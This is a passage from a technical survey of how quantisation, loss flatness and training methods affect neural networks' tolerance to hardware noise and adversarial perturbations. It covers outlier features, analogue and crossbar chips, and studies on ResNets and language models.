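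The penalty made an even bigger difference when Liang and colleagues trained language models in 8-bit arithmetic. The same GPT-2 architecture, with 1.6 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 93.3 without the penalty and 12.6 with it, compared with 13.8 in ordinary 16-bit training.

This result is some evidence against the idea that networks need outliers to control the scale of other activations. But training failed when Qiu, Huang and colleagues capped activations at 100 in a model with ordinary attention. Perhaps the network has time to find another solution under a gradual penalty but not under a hard cap. The models also differ in design, so the two results need not conflict.

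Optimiser settings can affect outlier features as much as a new block does. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports an average kurtosis above 600 in a standard transformer with 7 billion parameters. A redesigned block kept it below 10 and trained equally well. Increasing a small constant in the optimiser also kept it below 10 with the standard block, but made training much slower.

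Some of the largest gains come from changing structure and training together. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined a different optimiser, a simpler normalisation layer and an extra learned projection after the word embeddings. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 35.7 on ten tests at 4 bits, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with the usual optimiser, Adam. Because both structure and training changed, the nine-point gain can't be credited to either alone.

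All these methods require training from scratch, as *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) points out for training-time remedies, so they are no use to someone who already has a model to compress.

### Learning rates and the amount of data

Training also affects how well a network tolerates errors in its weights. Kumar and colleagues (2024) and Ouyang and colleagues (2024) argued that the more data a language model trains on, the more rounding its weights hurts it. If so, quantisation would do more damage as training sets keep growing. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that both groups mistook an effect of the learning rate for an effect of data.

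The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. When it falls gradually, training for longer also changes when it falls, so the effects of training length and learning rate are hard to separate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues studied models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of training and then dropped. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the relative increase in loss from rounding stayed roughly level for about ten trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate dropped.

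They tested this on a transformer with 160 million parameters, lowering the learning rate after different amounts of training, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. Rounding to 4 bits did similar damage in every case. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a learning rate that was held constant and then lowered, the damage no longer grew with data at 160 million parameters. It still grew at 70 million, though more slowly, so data may have some effect of its own.

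With size and structure fixed, two changes to training reduced the damage from rounding. The first was a higher peak learning rate. In one comparison, peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave similar unquantised losses, but 0.003 gave a better quantised model. The second was averaging the weights from several points in training. An averaged model trained at a constant learning rate was worse before rounding than models whose rate was lowered during training, but better than all of them after rounding to 3 bits.

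These results contradict the evidence on attention less directly than they seem to, because Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues mainly used GPTQ, which rounds weights, while gates and penalties mostly help with rounding activations. A network could have activations that are easy to round and still be sensitive to small changes in its weights. Most of their controlled experiments used small transformers, although they repeated the learning-rate comparison on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2-7B. Each comparison kept the structure fixed, so the results show that training matters but don't show that structure matters less.

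### Training with rounding and repairing models afterwards

Quantisation-aware training can recover some of the lost accuracy without a new architecture. *Attn-QAT* (2026) applied it to attention at 4 bits. Rounding attention without this training reduced scores on every test for Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1-70B. Training recovered only part of the loss for Llama 3.1-70B, which the researchers attributed mainly to a short training run and little tuning.

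Even with this training, some layers remain harder to round than others. *ReQAT* (2026) found that leaving the down-projections unrounded substantially lowered the training loss. A down-projection is the last matrix in a feed-forward block, and its input is the product of two other projections. Sun and colleagues attribute the largest activations to these same products.

The researchers could round that layer too if they first rotated its inputs. A rotation mixes the numbers in a block without changing the block's length as a vector, and applying the matching rotation to the weights leaves the layer's output the same. Mixing can spread an outlier of 60 evenly over a block of 128 values, changing each by only about 5.3. The 8-bit step would then fall from 0.47 to about 0.04. With rotation, the training loss was nearly the same as when the layer stayed unrounded.

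Rotation also works on models that are already trained, though less completely. *SmoothRot* (2025) combines rotation with rescaling individual channels, which reduced the accuracy gap between 4-bit and unquantised language models by about 10 to 30 per cent. *OffQ* (2026) still describes activation outliers as a key difficulty when weights, activations and stored attention data all use 4 bits, and tackles them by subtracting offsets.

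The choice of number format can also reduce some of the damage. *ReQAT* used rotation with one 4-bit format, MXFP4, but not with another, NVFP4, because NVFP4 has smaller groups and more precise scales. A transformer that needs a structural change, a penalty or a rotation on one chip may therefore need none of them on another chip that uses a different format with the same number of bits.

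## Whether flatness protects against both kinds of disturbance

Rounding and device noise both leave a network with slightly wrong weights. If the loss is flat around the trained weights, small changes to them barely raise it, so flatness helps against both almost by definition. The evidence that it also protects against adversarial perturbations is much weaker, and a network can be extremely flat at an image that it gets wrong. Many researchers have hoped for this protection because a single training method could then defend against both noisy chips and attackers.

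### Three things called flatness

Researchers have measured flatness by altering the weights, the inputs or the architecture. AdvRush's curvature penalty and Jung and colleagues' Hessian rankings both concern flatness with respect to the inputs.

Flatness across architectures is a newer idea. Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2025), in *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A2M)*, treat two NAS-Bench-201 cells as neighbours if they differ in the operation on one edge, so each cell has 6 × 4 = 24 neighbours. The most accurate cells mostly had neighbours of similar accuracy, while the neighbours of weaker cells varied more. To exploit this, they changed how gradient-based searches such as DARTS update the mixing weights α. In simplified form, the new update is

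α ← α − η · ∇L( α + ρ∇L(α) )

where η is the step size and L the validation loss. The program first moves α a short way uphill (a distance set by ρ), then uses the slope it finds there. This favours designs whose loss stays low when α changes a little. Across several existing search methods, the change raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 3.60 per cent.

All these tests used unaltered images and exact arithmetic. Flatness across architectures describes how little accuracy changes when, for example, a pooling operation replaces a convolution. Attackers alter the images instead, and faulty chips alter the arithmetic, so flatness doesn't correspond to either disturbance. It may not predict robustness to them either. In AnalogNAS-Bench, networks with almost equal digital accuracy differed widely on a noisy chip, so accuracy under noise could vary widely within a region of the search space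 that is flat without it.

### Turning a changed input into changed weights

Flat weights might protect against attacks because changing a model's input can have the same effect as changing its weights. If a linear model computes the score w·x, making every pixel 10 per cent brighter changes the score exactly as much as making every weight 10 per cent larger, because w·(1.1x) = (1.1w)·x.

The identity covers other perturbations too. Any perturbation of x is a rotated and shrunken copy of x itself, so it can be written as ΔAx, where A is a rotation and Δ is the length of the perturbation divided by the length of x. Then

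w(x + ΔAx) = (w + ΔwA)x

and the weights have changed by the same proportion as the input. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, moving every value by 8/255 changes the image by 6.3 per cent of its length. If the loss stayed flat under every weight change of that relative size, no attack within the usual budget could succeed.

Because the attacker chooses the perturbation, flatness in random directions isn't enough, and the loss has to be flat in every direction. The rotation A also differs from image to image, so the loss has to be flat for each image, not just on average.

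Nonlinearity causes a further problem. Suppose a network computes a feature φ(x) = max(0, x − 1) and then multiplies it by a weight w. At x = 1.01 the feature is 0.01. Raising x by 10 per cent, to 1.111, raises the feature to 0.111, and w would have to become about 11 times as large to have the same effect. At x = 0.95 the feature is zero, and a 10 per cent increase in x raises it to 0.045. No change to w can reproduce that, because w times zero is zero. A loss that is flat under 10 per cent changes to w therefore does not protect against 10 per cent changes to x.

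Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, repaired the argument by adding two conditions. They split a network into its last layer, with weights w, and the earlier layers, which turn an image x into a list of features φ(x). If the earlier layers have a gain of at most L and the features always have a length of at least r, perturbing the image by a length δ is equivalent to changing w by a proportion of at most Lδ/r. In the example above, the features are close to zero, so r is tiny and this bound is very large.

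### What the sharpness formula contains

A proof can use flatness only if it is defined so that trivial changes to the network don't affect it. Raw curvature doesn't meet this condition. Many networks normalise the output of each layer, so doubling a layer's weights doesn't change the network's answer. But the weights must then change by twice as much to raise the loss by the same amount, so the second derivative of the loss falls to a quarter. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) reports a largest curvature of 1,990 in an adversarially trained network. Scaling the weights up reduced it to 505 and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, with no change in robustness.

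Walter and colleagues used a measure called relative sharpness, which multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. For the last layer and the usual cross-entropy loss, they showed that it equals

κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · Σᵢ φᵢ²

where pⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j. A low κ means a flat loss. If someone halves the features and doubles the last layer's weights, the first and last factors cancel and κ stays the same.

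With this measure they proved a local guarantee. If the network has k classes and m features, a perturbation of length δ raises the loss by at most

(L²δ² / 2r²) · κ + (kmL⁶ / 24r³) · δ³

The result assumes that no input is longer than 1 and that the slope of the loss with respect to w is zero. At a minimum of the training loss, the slope is zero on average over the images, but it need not be zero for each image.

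Reducing κ shrinks only the first term. With κ = 0, the loss can rise by no more than t as long as δ is below

(r / L²) · (24t / km)^(1/3)

A loss increase of 0.69 is enough to take an image from near certainty to a probability of one half. For a ResNet-18 with ten classes and 512 features, the guaranteed distance for that increase is 0.148/L in the most favourable case, where r is as large as L. The usual budget, a perturbation of 8/255 in every value, has length 0.031 if a completely white image has length 1. A perfectly flat network would thus have a guarantee at that budget only if L, the gain of its earlier layers, were below about 5, and gains in ordinary networks are usually much larger. Walter and colleagues say they did not intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

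The middle factor of κ is a bigger problem because it shrinks as the network becomes more confident. With two classes and a confidence of 0.9, the sum is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. At a confidence of 0.999 it is 0.002, so the loss is about 90 times flatter if nothing else changes. The formula does not include the correct label, so a network that is 99.9 per cent sure that a dog is a cat has as flat a loss as one that is equally sure of the right answer.

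Multiplying a network's last layer by a constant larger than 1 makes the network more confident. Multiplying by 10 raises a confidence of 0.9 to within a billionth of 1. The factor ‖w‖² in κ rises 100-fold, but κ itself falls about three-million-fold. The highest score stays the highest for every possible image, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before.

### Attacks that end in flat regions

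Walter and colleagues used this trick to vary sharpness without retraining. They trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and multiplied the last layer by factors from 0.25 to 50. They attacked the networks with perturbations of Euclidean length 0.025, about a seventieth of the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 90.33 per cent accuracy under this weak attack.

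Flatter networks showed smaller rises in loss, as the theory predicts. When the network was scaled by a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost level as the perturbation grew, then rose sharply. The level stretch was wider for images where the loss was flatter to begin with. But scaling did not change the networks' classifications, so the distance to the nearest misclassified image stayed the same.

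Under ten steps of PGD at the usual budget of 8/255, the unscaled ResNet-18 had an accuracy of zero. Multiplying its last layer by 100 raised that to 93 per cent, its full accuracy on unaltered images. But the adversarial images made for the unscaled network still fooled the scaled networks every time. PGD had failed because the loss was too flat to give it a useful gradient, a weakness that Croce and Hein had found earlier. Flatness therefore correlated strongly with PGD accuracy in this experiment, even though the flatter networks were no more robust.

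They also measured sharpness at each step of a PGD attack. Sharpness rose quickly, peaked, and then fell almost to zero while the loss remained high. The peak is at the decision boundary, where the network's predictions are least confident. Beyond it, the perturbed input enters a region where the network gives the wrong answer with high confidence, which they call the "uncanny valley". Sharpness rose and fell similarly in attacks on three language models.

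In a preliminary test, a simple threshold on sharpness separated adversarial from unaltered images with 92 per cent accuracy, but the attacker did not know about the threshold. An attack that stopped before the network became so confident might well evade it.

The strongest evidence against flatness as a measure of robustness comes from an adversarially trained ResNet. Its loss stayed level over distances about 20 times as large as in the ordinary network, so it was far more robust, but its average curvature was higher (1.0 compared with 0.6). Adversarially trained networks are less confident, which makes them look sharper.

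### Flatness of the loss under attack

Stutz and colleagues found a much closer link between flatness and robustness, but they measured something different. They disturbed the weights and attacked the images at the same time:

average over ν of [ max over δ of L(w + ν, x + δ, y) ] − max over δ of L(w, x + δ, y)

Here ν is a random change to the weights, up to half the length of each layer's weight vector. Making the size of the change proportional to the weights removes the rescaling problem. The attack is recomputed for every disturbed network, since an old attack might fail against new weights. A worst-case version searches for the most harmful ν within a much smaller radius.

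Stutz and colleagues applied this measure to many adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, mostly ResNet-18s trained in different ways. Networks with a lower loss under attack tended to be flatter, with a Pearson correlation of 0.85 and a Spearman correlation of 0.87. For the worst-case version of the measure, the Pearson correlation was only 0.54. They stress that flatness of the ordinary loss can't be expected to show the same pattern.

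The next table gives some of their results. Error rates are percentages under AutoAttack, and sharpness values are from the end of training. Adversarial weight perturbation trains against the worst small changes to both the weights and the images. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat regions.

| Training | Error at end of training | Error with early stopping | Sharpness, random ν | Sharpness, worst ν |
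|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 62.8 | 54.6 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| With SiLU in place of ReLU | 60.0 | 53.7 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| With Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 56.9 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| With adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3 | 53.6 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| With stronger image augmentation (AutoAugment) | 54.0 | 53.5 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| With extra unlabelled images | 48.9 | 48.9 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

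The two error columns suggest that flatness tracks how much a network overfits. Adversarially trained networks often reach a point after which more training makes them more robust on the training images but less robust on new ones. Standard adversarial training lost 8.2 points of robustness on new images this way, and adversarial weight perturbation lost only 0.7. Early stopping, which uses the network saved at its best epoch, shrinks the gap between the two methods from 8.5 points to 1.0.

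The same happens across all the methods. At the end of training, the most robust group averaged 54.3 per cent error, while the least robust averaged 61.0 and was three times as sharp. With early stopping, the averages were 53.6 and 54.4. Flatness is therefore a good sign that a network has not overfitted, but it explains little of how robust each method can be at its best. Early stopping also produced flatter networks, so it may work partly by finding flat regions.

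Entropy-SGD produced the flattest network under random changes to the weights, but with early stopping it made more errors than standard training did.

Flatness with respect to the inputs may conflict with flatness with respect to the weights. Walter and colleagues cite Kanai and colleagues (2023), who concluded that making the loss smoother with respect to the inputs often makes it less flat with respect to the weights.

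### Training for noisy weights

The link between flatness and hardware noise needs no such detour, because the noise changes the weights directly. If each weight has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the average loss is approximately

L(w) + ½σ² · (sum of the curvatures in all directions)

The slope of the loss doesn't matter for random hardware noise, because errors in opposite directions are equally likely and their effects through the slope cancel on average. An attacker who alters the weights would use both the slope and the direction of greatest curvature.

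These two kinds of flatness can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 weights. The first has a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in the rest, while the second has a curvature of 1 in every direction. The first is 100 times as sharp in its worst direction, but random noise raises its loss by 50σ², compared with 500σ² for the second.

In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, a study led by Sandia National Laboratories, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) compared training methods aimed at each kind of disturbance. One method adds random noise to the weights, as hardware-aware training does. The other, SAM, moves the weights a single step in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the update there. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and tested it with random weight noise, scaled to the largest weight in each filter as on a crossbar.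 The figures are percentages, averaged over three trained networks and ten draws of noise for each.

| Training | No test noise | Test noise 0.02 | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.31 | 77.24 | 56.21 | 47.09 |
| Random noise of 0.02 | 78.86 | 77.64 | 67.11 | 50.12 |
| Random noise of 0.05 | 78.69 | 77.65 | 70.43 | 56.55 |
| Random noise of 0.07 | 77.17 | 76.32 | 70.51 | 59.39 |
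| Random noise of 0.08 | 77.05 | 76.24 | 70.96 | 61.36 |
| SAM (ρ = 0.3) | 80.27 | 79.12 | 66.51 | 52.93 |

Training with random noise raised accuracy at a test noise of 0.07 from 47.09 to 61.36 per cent, without any change to the architecture. It lowered accuracy by about two points when there was no test noise.

At every test noise level, the best training noise was higher than the test noise. This is surprising, since engineers usually try to simulate the chip as exactly as they can. Jacobson and colleagues explain it with a bound on the loss on new images:

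loss on new images with noise σ_test ≤ loss on training images with noise σ_train + h( ‖w‖² / σ_train² )

The bound holds when σ_train is larger than σ_test, both are small and the loss curves upwards overall. h rises with its argument. More training noise raises the first term, the training loss, because the training images become harder to fit. It lowers the second term, h, because a network can memorise details of its training images by setting its weights very precisely, and noise makes such precise settings useless. Extra noise is worthwhile as long as h falls by more than the training loss rises.

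An engineer can't use the bound to choose how much noise to add. For a network with 11 million weights and 50,000 training images, h drops below 1 only when the noise is about seven times as large as a typical weight, which would destroy the network. The experiments on Tiny ImageNet are better evidence. With a test noise of 0.02, the network trained with noise of 0.08 classified 82.11 per cent of its training images correctly, compared with 99.85 per cent for the one trained with noise of 0.02. Yet it did slightly better on new images, with 64.17 per cent against 63.27. At a test noise of 0.05, its lead on new images grew to more than ten percentage points.

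The gain from training with more noise than is used in testing is much smaller than the gain from training with noise at all. At a test noise of 0.07, training at the same level gives 59.39 per cent accuracy, and training at 0.08 adds two points. Accuracy varied by more than two points between draws of the test noise, so this difference is uncertain, but it recurs at other noise levels and on Tiny ImageNet.

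SAM, which trains at the worst-case point, had the highest accuracy at a test noise of 0.02 but fell well behind training with random noise at 0.07. Increasing ρ, which sets the size of SAM's step, did not help. At ρ = 0.8, accuracy under the heaviest noise was only 19.02 per cent. Jacobson and colleagues traced this to the early epochs, when a large step quickly takes the network into a flat region with a high loss. The gradient there is so small that training almost stops.

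The problem was smaller when the perturbation started at zero and increased gradually during training. With the best schedule, accuracy at a test noise of 0.07 rose from 61.36 to 65.27 per cent for training with random noise and from 53.61 to 60.24 per cent for SAM. Rasch and colleagues had also found that increasing the noise over several epochs improved hardware-aware training.

The study then simulated the programming errors of two kinds of memory. On resistive memory, which has large errors, accuracy was 65.61 per cent with ordinary training, 68.42 with SAM at its best constant setting and 73.96 with random noise added in training. SAM did best on SONOS flash memory, whose errors are about a tenth as large. But the ordinary network's accuracy there was 79.31 per cent, the same as without noise, so SAM's lead on SONOS reflects better accuracy in general, not greater tolerance of noise.

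An engineer doesn't need to know the exact distribution of the errors. When the test noise came from a distribution with more frequent large errors, networks trained on normally distributed noise did almost as well as networks trained on that distribution (68.00 against 68.27 per cent at the highest noise level). The scale of the perturbation needs more care. *SAMSON* (2022), an earlier sharpness-aware method, scales each weight's perturbation to the range of weights in its layer, much as a crossbar's errors depend on its largest weights.

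### Does flatness belong to the architecture?

If some architectures were flat by nature, a search could select them before any careful training. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GeNAS*, tried this. Their candidates inherited weights from a shared supernet. For each one, they added random noise of three sizes to the weights and measured the validation loss. With ℓᵢ for the loss at noise level σᵢ, the score is

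1 / ( Σᵢ |ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ| / (σᵢ₊₁ − σᵢ) + a · ℓ₁ / σ₁ )

The sum measures how steeply the loss rises with noise. The last term measures how high the loss is to begin with, and the parameter a sets its weight.

Flatness alone predicted accuracy poorly. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, the score based only on flatness (a = 0) had a Kendall correlation of 0.18 with the networks' true accuracy. The least accurate architectures had the flattest loss. A network that gives nearly the same class scores to every image has a high loss, and changing its weights slightly has little effect on that loss.

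Setting a to 1 raised the correlation to 0.60. Jeong and colleagues conclude that a good architecture needs a loss that is both low and flat. In their results, however, a low loss appears to matter far more, because the correlation was still 0.58 with a = 16, which makes the level of the loss count much more than its flatness. The measure also depends on how far one moves the weights. Doubling the middle and largest noise levels cut the correlation on a set of small ImageNet pictures from 0.58 to 0.24.

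The full score worked somewhat better as a search tool in the larger DARTS space. Searching on CIFAR-100 and retraining on ImageNet gave 76.05 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.37 for a search that scored accuracy alone. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually confusing photographs, the figures were 5.65 and 3.91 per cent. Jeong and colleagues did not test attacks or noisy hardware, so whether the score helps against either is unknown.

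Training changes flatness a great deal even when the architecture stays the same. In the table from Stutz and colleagues, replacing the usual optimiser with Entropy-SGD made the same ResNet-18 more than four times as flat under random changes to its weights. Changing the activation function, which is a change to the architecture, made the network sharper under random changes but flatter in the worst case. Similarly, in FlatNAS, SAM accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the weights' tolerance, and the architecture search added very little. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes theoretical work in which gradient descent with larger steps settles in flatter regions.

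Architecture still affects how well noise training works. Jacobson and colleagues trained several networks with random noise and tested them at a noise level of 0.07. Accuracy rose from 51.10 per cent for ResNet-9 to 64.87 for ResNet-50, and a 16-layer WideResNet reached 66.23. Deeper networks were also more accurate at low noise, which explains only part of the difference. Between test noise of 0.02 and 0.07, ResNet-9 lost 21.6 points and ResNet-50 lost 14.9.

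They suggest that the WideResNet has a naturally smoother loss, because it gained only one point when the training noise increased gradually, whereas ResNet-50 gained more than four. With that schedule, ResNet-50 reached 69.35 per cent and the WideResNet 67.19, so which architecture scored higher depended on how training introduced the noise.

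## Whether the two kinds of robustness go together

Training with random weight noise helps a network tolerate a noisy chip. Several groups report that the chip's noise also makes the network harder to fool with adversarial perturbations, which would give a designer both kinds of robustness. However, most of their evidence concerns attackers who don't know about the noise or don't allow for it.

### Attacks on a phase-change chip

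Lammie and colleagues at IBM published the most direct test in *Nature Communications* in February 2025. They ran a small ResNet on a 64-core phase-change chip and attacked it with CIFAR-10 images altered by PGD, Square Attack and OnePixel. The last two need no gradients, and OnePixel changes only a few pixels in each image.

They measured attack success, the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes the network to misclassify. In exact arithmetic, the original network classified 88.4 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and a PGD attack of only two steps succeeded on 85.3 per cent of those, so the network's robust accuracy under this weak attack was about 13 per cent.

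| Platform | Accuracy on unaltered images (per cent) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, exact arithmetic | 88.42 | Highest |
| After hardware-aware training, exact arithmetic | 87.80 | Lower |
| Digital chip with 4-bit weights | 86.56 | Lower still |
| Simulated analogue chip | 84.85 | Close to the real chip |
| Real analogue chip | 84.31 | Lowest |

The real chip was the hardest platform to fool under each of the three attacks. In simulations, the analogue chip also gave the most protection to a larger image classifier and to RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters.

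To find out which errors were responsible, Lammie and colleagues simulated one kind of noise at a time, setting each to lower ordinary accuracy by 5 points. Output noise made the network harder to fool than weight noise did. They suggest this is because output noise doesn't depend on the input. When they mixed the two, keeping the same drop in accuracy, attack success rose roughly in line with the share of weight noise.

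Attack success was about the same whether the simulation drew the noise once, like a programming error, or redrew it for every batch, like read noise. This is odd because a network with fixed errors is an ordinary network with slightly different weights, and there is no obvious reason for it to be harder to attack than the original. One possible explanation is that the attacks were prepared on one draw of the errors and tested on another. In that case, the errors would protect a chip only from attackers who can't measure them.

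In the hardest test, the attacker had the chip itself. PGD requires a network's weights, and the weights on a chip differ from the intended ones, so Lammie and colleagues estimated the actual weights. They sent 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar and found the weights that best explained the outputs. They also recorded the inputs to every layer as the chip classified an image. They used the estimated weights and recorded inputs to compute the gradient on an ordinary computer, then altered the image and ran it through the chip again. The process is slow, so they attacked only 1,000 images.

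Images that the attacker prepared on the chip itself fooled it more often than images prepared on the simulated chip. But these attacks still succeeded less often than attacks on the digital chip, where the attacker could predict every rounding error. The attacker would also have to prepare new images for each chip, since no two chips have the same programming errors.

### Testing a network that changes its answer

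Randomness can make a network harder to attack without making it more robust. PGD follows the gradient, and when each gradient comes from a different noisy version of the network, some of its steps cancel. The harmful perturbation is still there, and the attack has only failed to find it. An attacker who allows for the noise ξ in the weights looks for the perturbation that does the most harm on average:

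max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ average over ξ of L(θ + ξ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, the attacker averages the gradient over M draws of the noise at each step, which cuts its random error by a factor of √M. *QShield* (2026), a study of networks that are part quantum circuit, used both a simple and an adaptive test. The simple test, run with a software library's default settings, had ten PGD steps, one pass per gradient and 500 Square Attack queries. The adaptive test had 100 steps, ten draws per gradient and 5,000 queries. Increasing the draws from ten to 30 changed PGD's success rate by about one percentage point at most, so averaging need not take much computation.

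Noise that changes with each reading also gives an attacker more chances. Suppose an altered image is misclassified in 30 per cent of readings. If the attacker can submit it ten times, the probability of at least one misclassification is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. A system that took a majority vote over many readings would nearly always classify the same image correctly.

Noise can provide real protection through voting. *Random heterogeneous spiking neural network for adversarial defense* describes randomised smoothing, which adds normally distributed noise to the input and comes with a proof of robustness to perturbations of limited Euclidean length. The network classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote can't change much. An analogue chip that processes an image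 once, with noise inside its layers, has no such guarantee.

The IBM tests partly address the objection. Two of the attacks use no gradients, so noisy gradients can't be the whole explanation, although noise can still disrupt an attack that compares scores across readings. Fitting the weights to 2,000 readings also averages out much of the flicker. But Lammie and colleagues don't describe averaging gradients over repeated passes, and they left most attack settings at a library's defaults. The chip made weak attacks less successful on networks without adversarial training, but a longer attack with averaged gradients might remove much of that benefit.

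### Adversarially trained networks on a crossbar

In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) used simulations to test whether a chip's noise adds to the protection from adversarial training. They adversarially trained narrow and wide versions of 10-layer and 20-layer ResNets, using perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 8/255. They then simulated the networks on crossbars of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 resistive devices.

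The errors in this study were mostly distortions caused by wire resistance and device behaviour. A small neural network fitted to circuit simulations predicted them from the voltages and conductances. The attacker knew the weights of the attacked network but not that it would run on a crossbar.

The table gives accuracy for the narrow 10-layer network on CIFAR-10, in per cent, on exact digital hardware and then on the larger crossbar.

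| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 2/255 | Adversarial training at 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.85 → 86.51 | 84.55 → 75.98 | 75.22 → 69.27 |
| PGD, 2/255 | 1.02 → 6.53 | 69.42 → 66.26 | 67.25 → 62.88 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0 → 0 | 16.20 → 27.79 | 37.69 → 42.20 |
| Square Attack, 8/255 | 0.32 → 49.35 | 57.14 → 63.75 | 58.77 → 62.09 |

The first column of results shows that testing with a single attack can be misleading. The undefended network's accuracy under Square Attack rises from almost zero to 49 per cent on the crossbar. But PGD, with the same budget and without access to the crossbar, still makes the network misclassify every image. Robust accuracy under a set of attacks counts only the images classified correctly under all of them, so here it is zero with or without the crossbar.

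For adversarially trained networks, the crossbar lowered accuracy on unaltered images and under weak PGD attacks. It raised accuracy only when the attack's budget was larger than the one used in training, and not always then. On CIFAR-100, for example, the narrow 20-layer network trained with a budget of 6/255 scored 20.12 per cent on digital hardware and 18.21 per cent on the larger crossbar under PGD at 8/255.

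An attacker with access to the crossbar would probably remove much of the gain. When Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) simulated such attackers in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, the crossbar protected undefended networks considerably less. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues replaced the crossbar's distortions with random noise of the same average size in each layer, and the gain in robust accuracy fell by about half. Much of the benefit therefore came from the particular pattern of the distortions, which an attacker with the hardware could learn.

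Adversarial training also made the networks less robust to hardware noise. On the smaller crossbar, ordinary networks lost an average of 3.4 points of accuracy on unaltered images and adversarially trained ones lost 6.2. On the larger crossbar, the losses were 6.4 and 10.3 points. Tao and colleagues describe this as twice the loss, but the ratios are about 1.8 and 1.6.

They traced the difference to the later layers, where errors were larger relative to the signal. One of their measures, the layer cushion, is the smallest value over all images of

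‖Aφ‖ / ( ‖A‖ · ‖φ‖ )

where φ is the input to a layer, A is its weight matrix and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Suppose a layer triples one feature and leaves another unchanged. Its weights have size √10, so the ratio is 0.95 for an image that uses only the first feature and 0.32 for one that uses only the second. Random noise contains some of both features, so it drowns out the second image's signal more easily. In the 10-layer networks, adversarial training lowered the cushion in most of the later layers.

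Tao and colleagues also blame sharper minima in the weights. If they are right, adversarial weight perturbation would be an obvious method to try on a crossbar, because it led to flatter minima in Stutz and colleagues' experiments.

Architecture may affect how much tolerance to hardware noise a network loses with adversarial training. With ordinary training, the narrow and wide 20-layer networks lost 9.5 and 9.8 points on the larger crossbar. With adversarial training at 4/255, the narrow one lost 20.1 points, more than any other network in the study. A network with little spare capacity may be less able to tolerate both hardware noise and adversarial perturbations, but one pair of networks is weak evidence.

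Training a network to tolerate hardware errors can also make it more robust to adversarial attacks. Mehonic and colleagues (2025), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, report a significant improvement in adversarial robustness, even when the trainer knew little about which device errors to expect. Lammie and colleagues saw the same tendency when they ran their retrained network in exact arithmetic. Still, hardware-aware training is not a substitute for adversarial training. The retrained network was harder to fool than the network it was compared with, but that network was weak enough for a two-step attack to defeat.

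### Rounding and attacks

Quantising a network's input erases some small perturbations but enlarges others. Suppose a network rounds each pixel to one of 16 levels, 17/255 apart. If an attacker changes a pixel by 8/255, the change disappears when the pixel still rounds to the same level, and otherwise it becomes 17/255. If pixel values are spread evenly, the larger change happens in 8 cases out of 17. The average change is therefore still 8/255 in the direction the attacker chose, so rounding does not weaken the attack on average.

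Rounding makes a network's adversarial robustness harder to test. The slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow unless the attacker computes the gradient as if there were no rounding. An attack that doesn't do this can make a quantised network look robust when it isn't.

The published results are mixed, as this reasoning would suggest. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) cites earlier work in which quantisation improved or reduced robustness depending on the strength of the attack. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) cites a study in which robustness did not rise or fall steadily with the number of bits. According to *Breaking TinyML* (2026), Costa and colleagues found that 8-bit networks on small devices were more robust than full-precision networks to some attacks,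 but they used existing attacks without adapting them to the hardware.

Results for language models don't clearly favour either quantised or original versions. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) changed characters, words or whole sentences in the instructions given to 12 code-writing models. The quantised version was more robust in 51.59 per cent of comparisons and the original in 42.86 per cent, with the rest tied. The smallest number of comparisons that fits these percentages is 126, split 65 to 54 with seven ties. If those comparisons were independent, chance alone would often produce a lead of that size. Quantisation tended to make models with 1 to 3 billion parameters more robust, but the original versions of two larger models, LLaMA-8B and StarCoder-7B, were more robust than the quantised ones.

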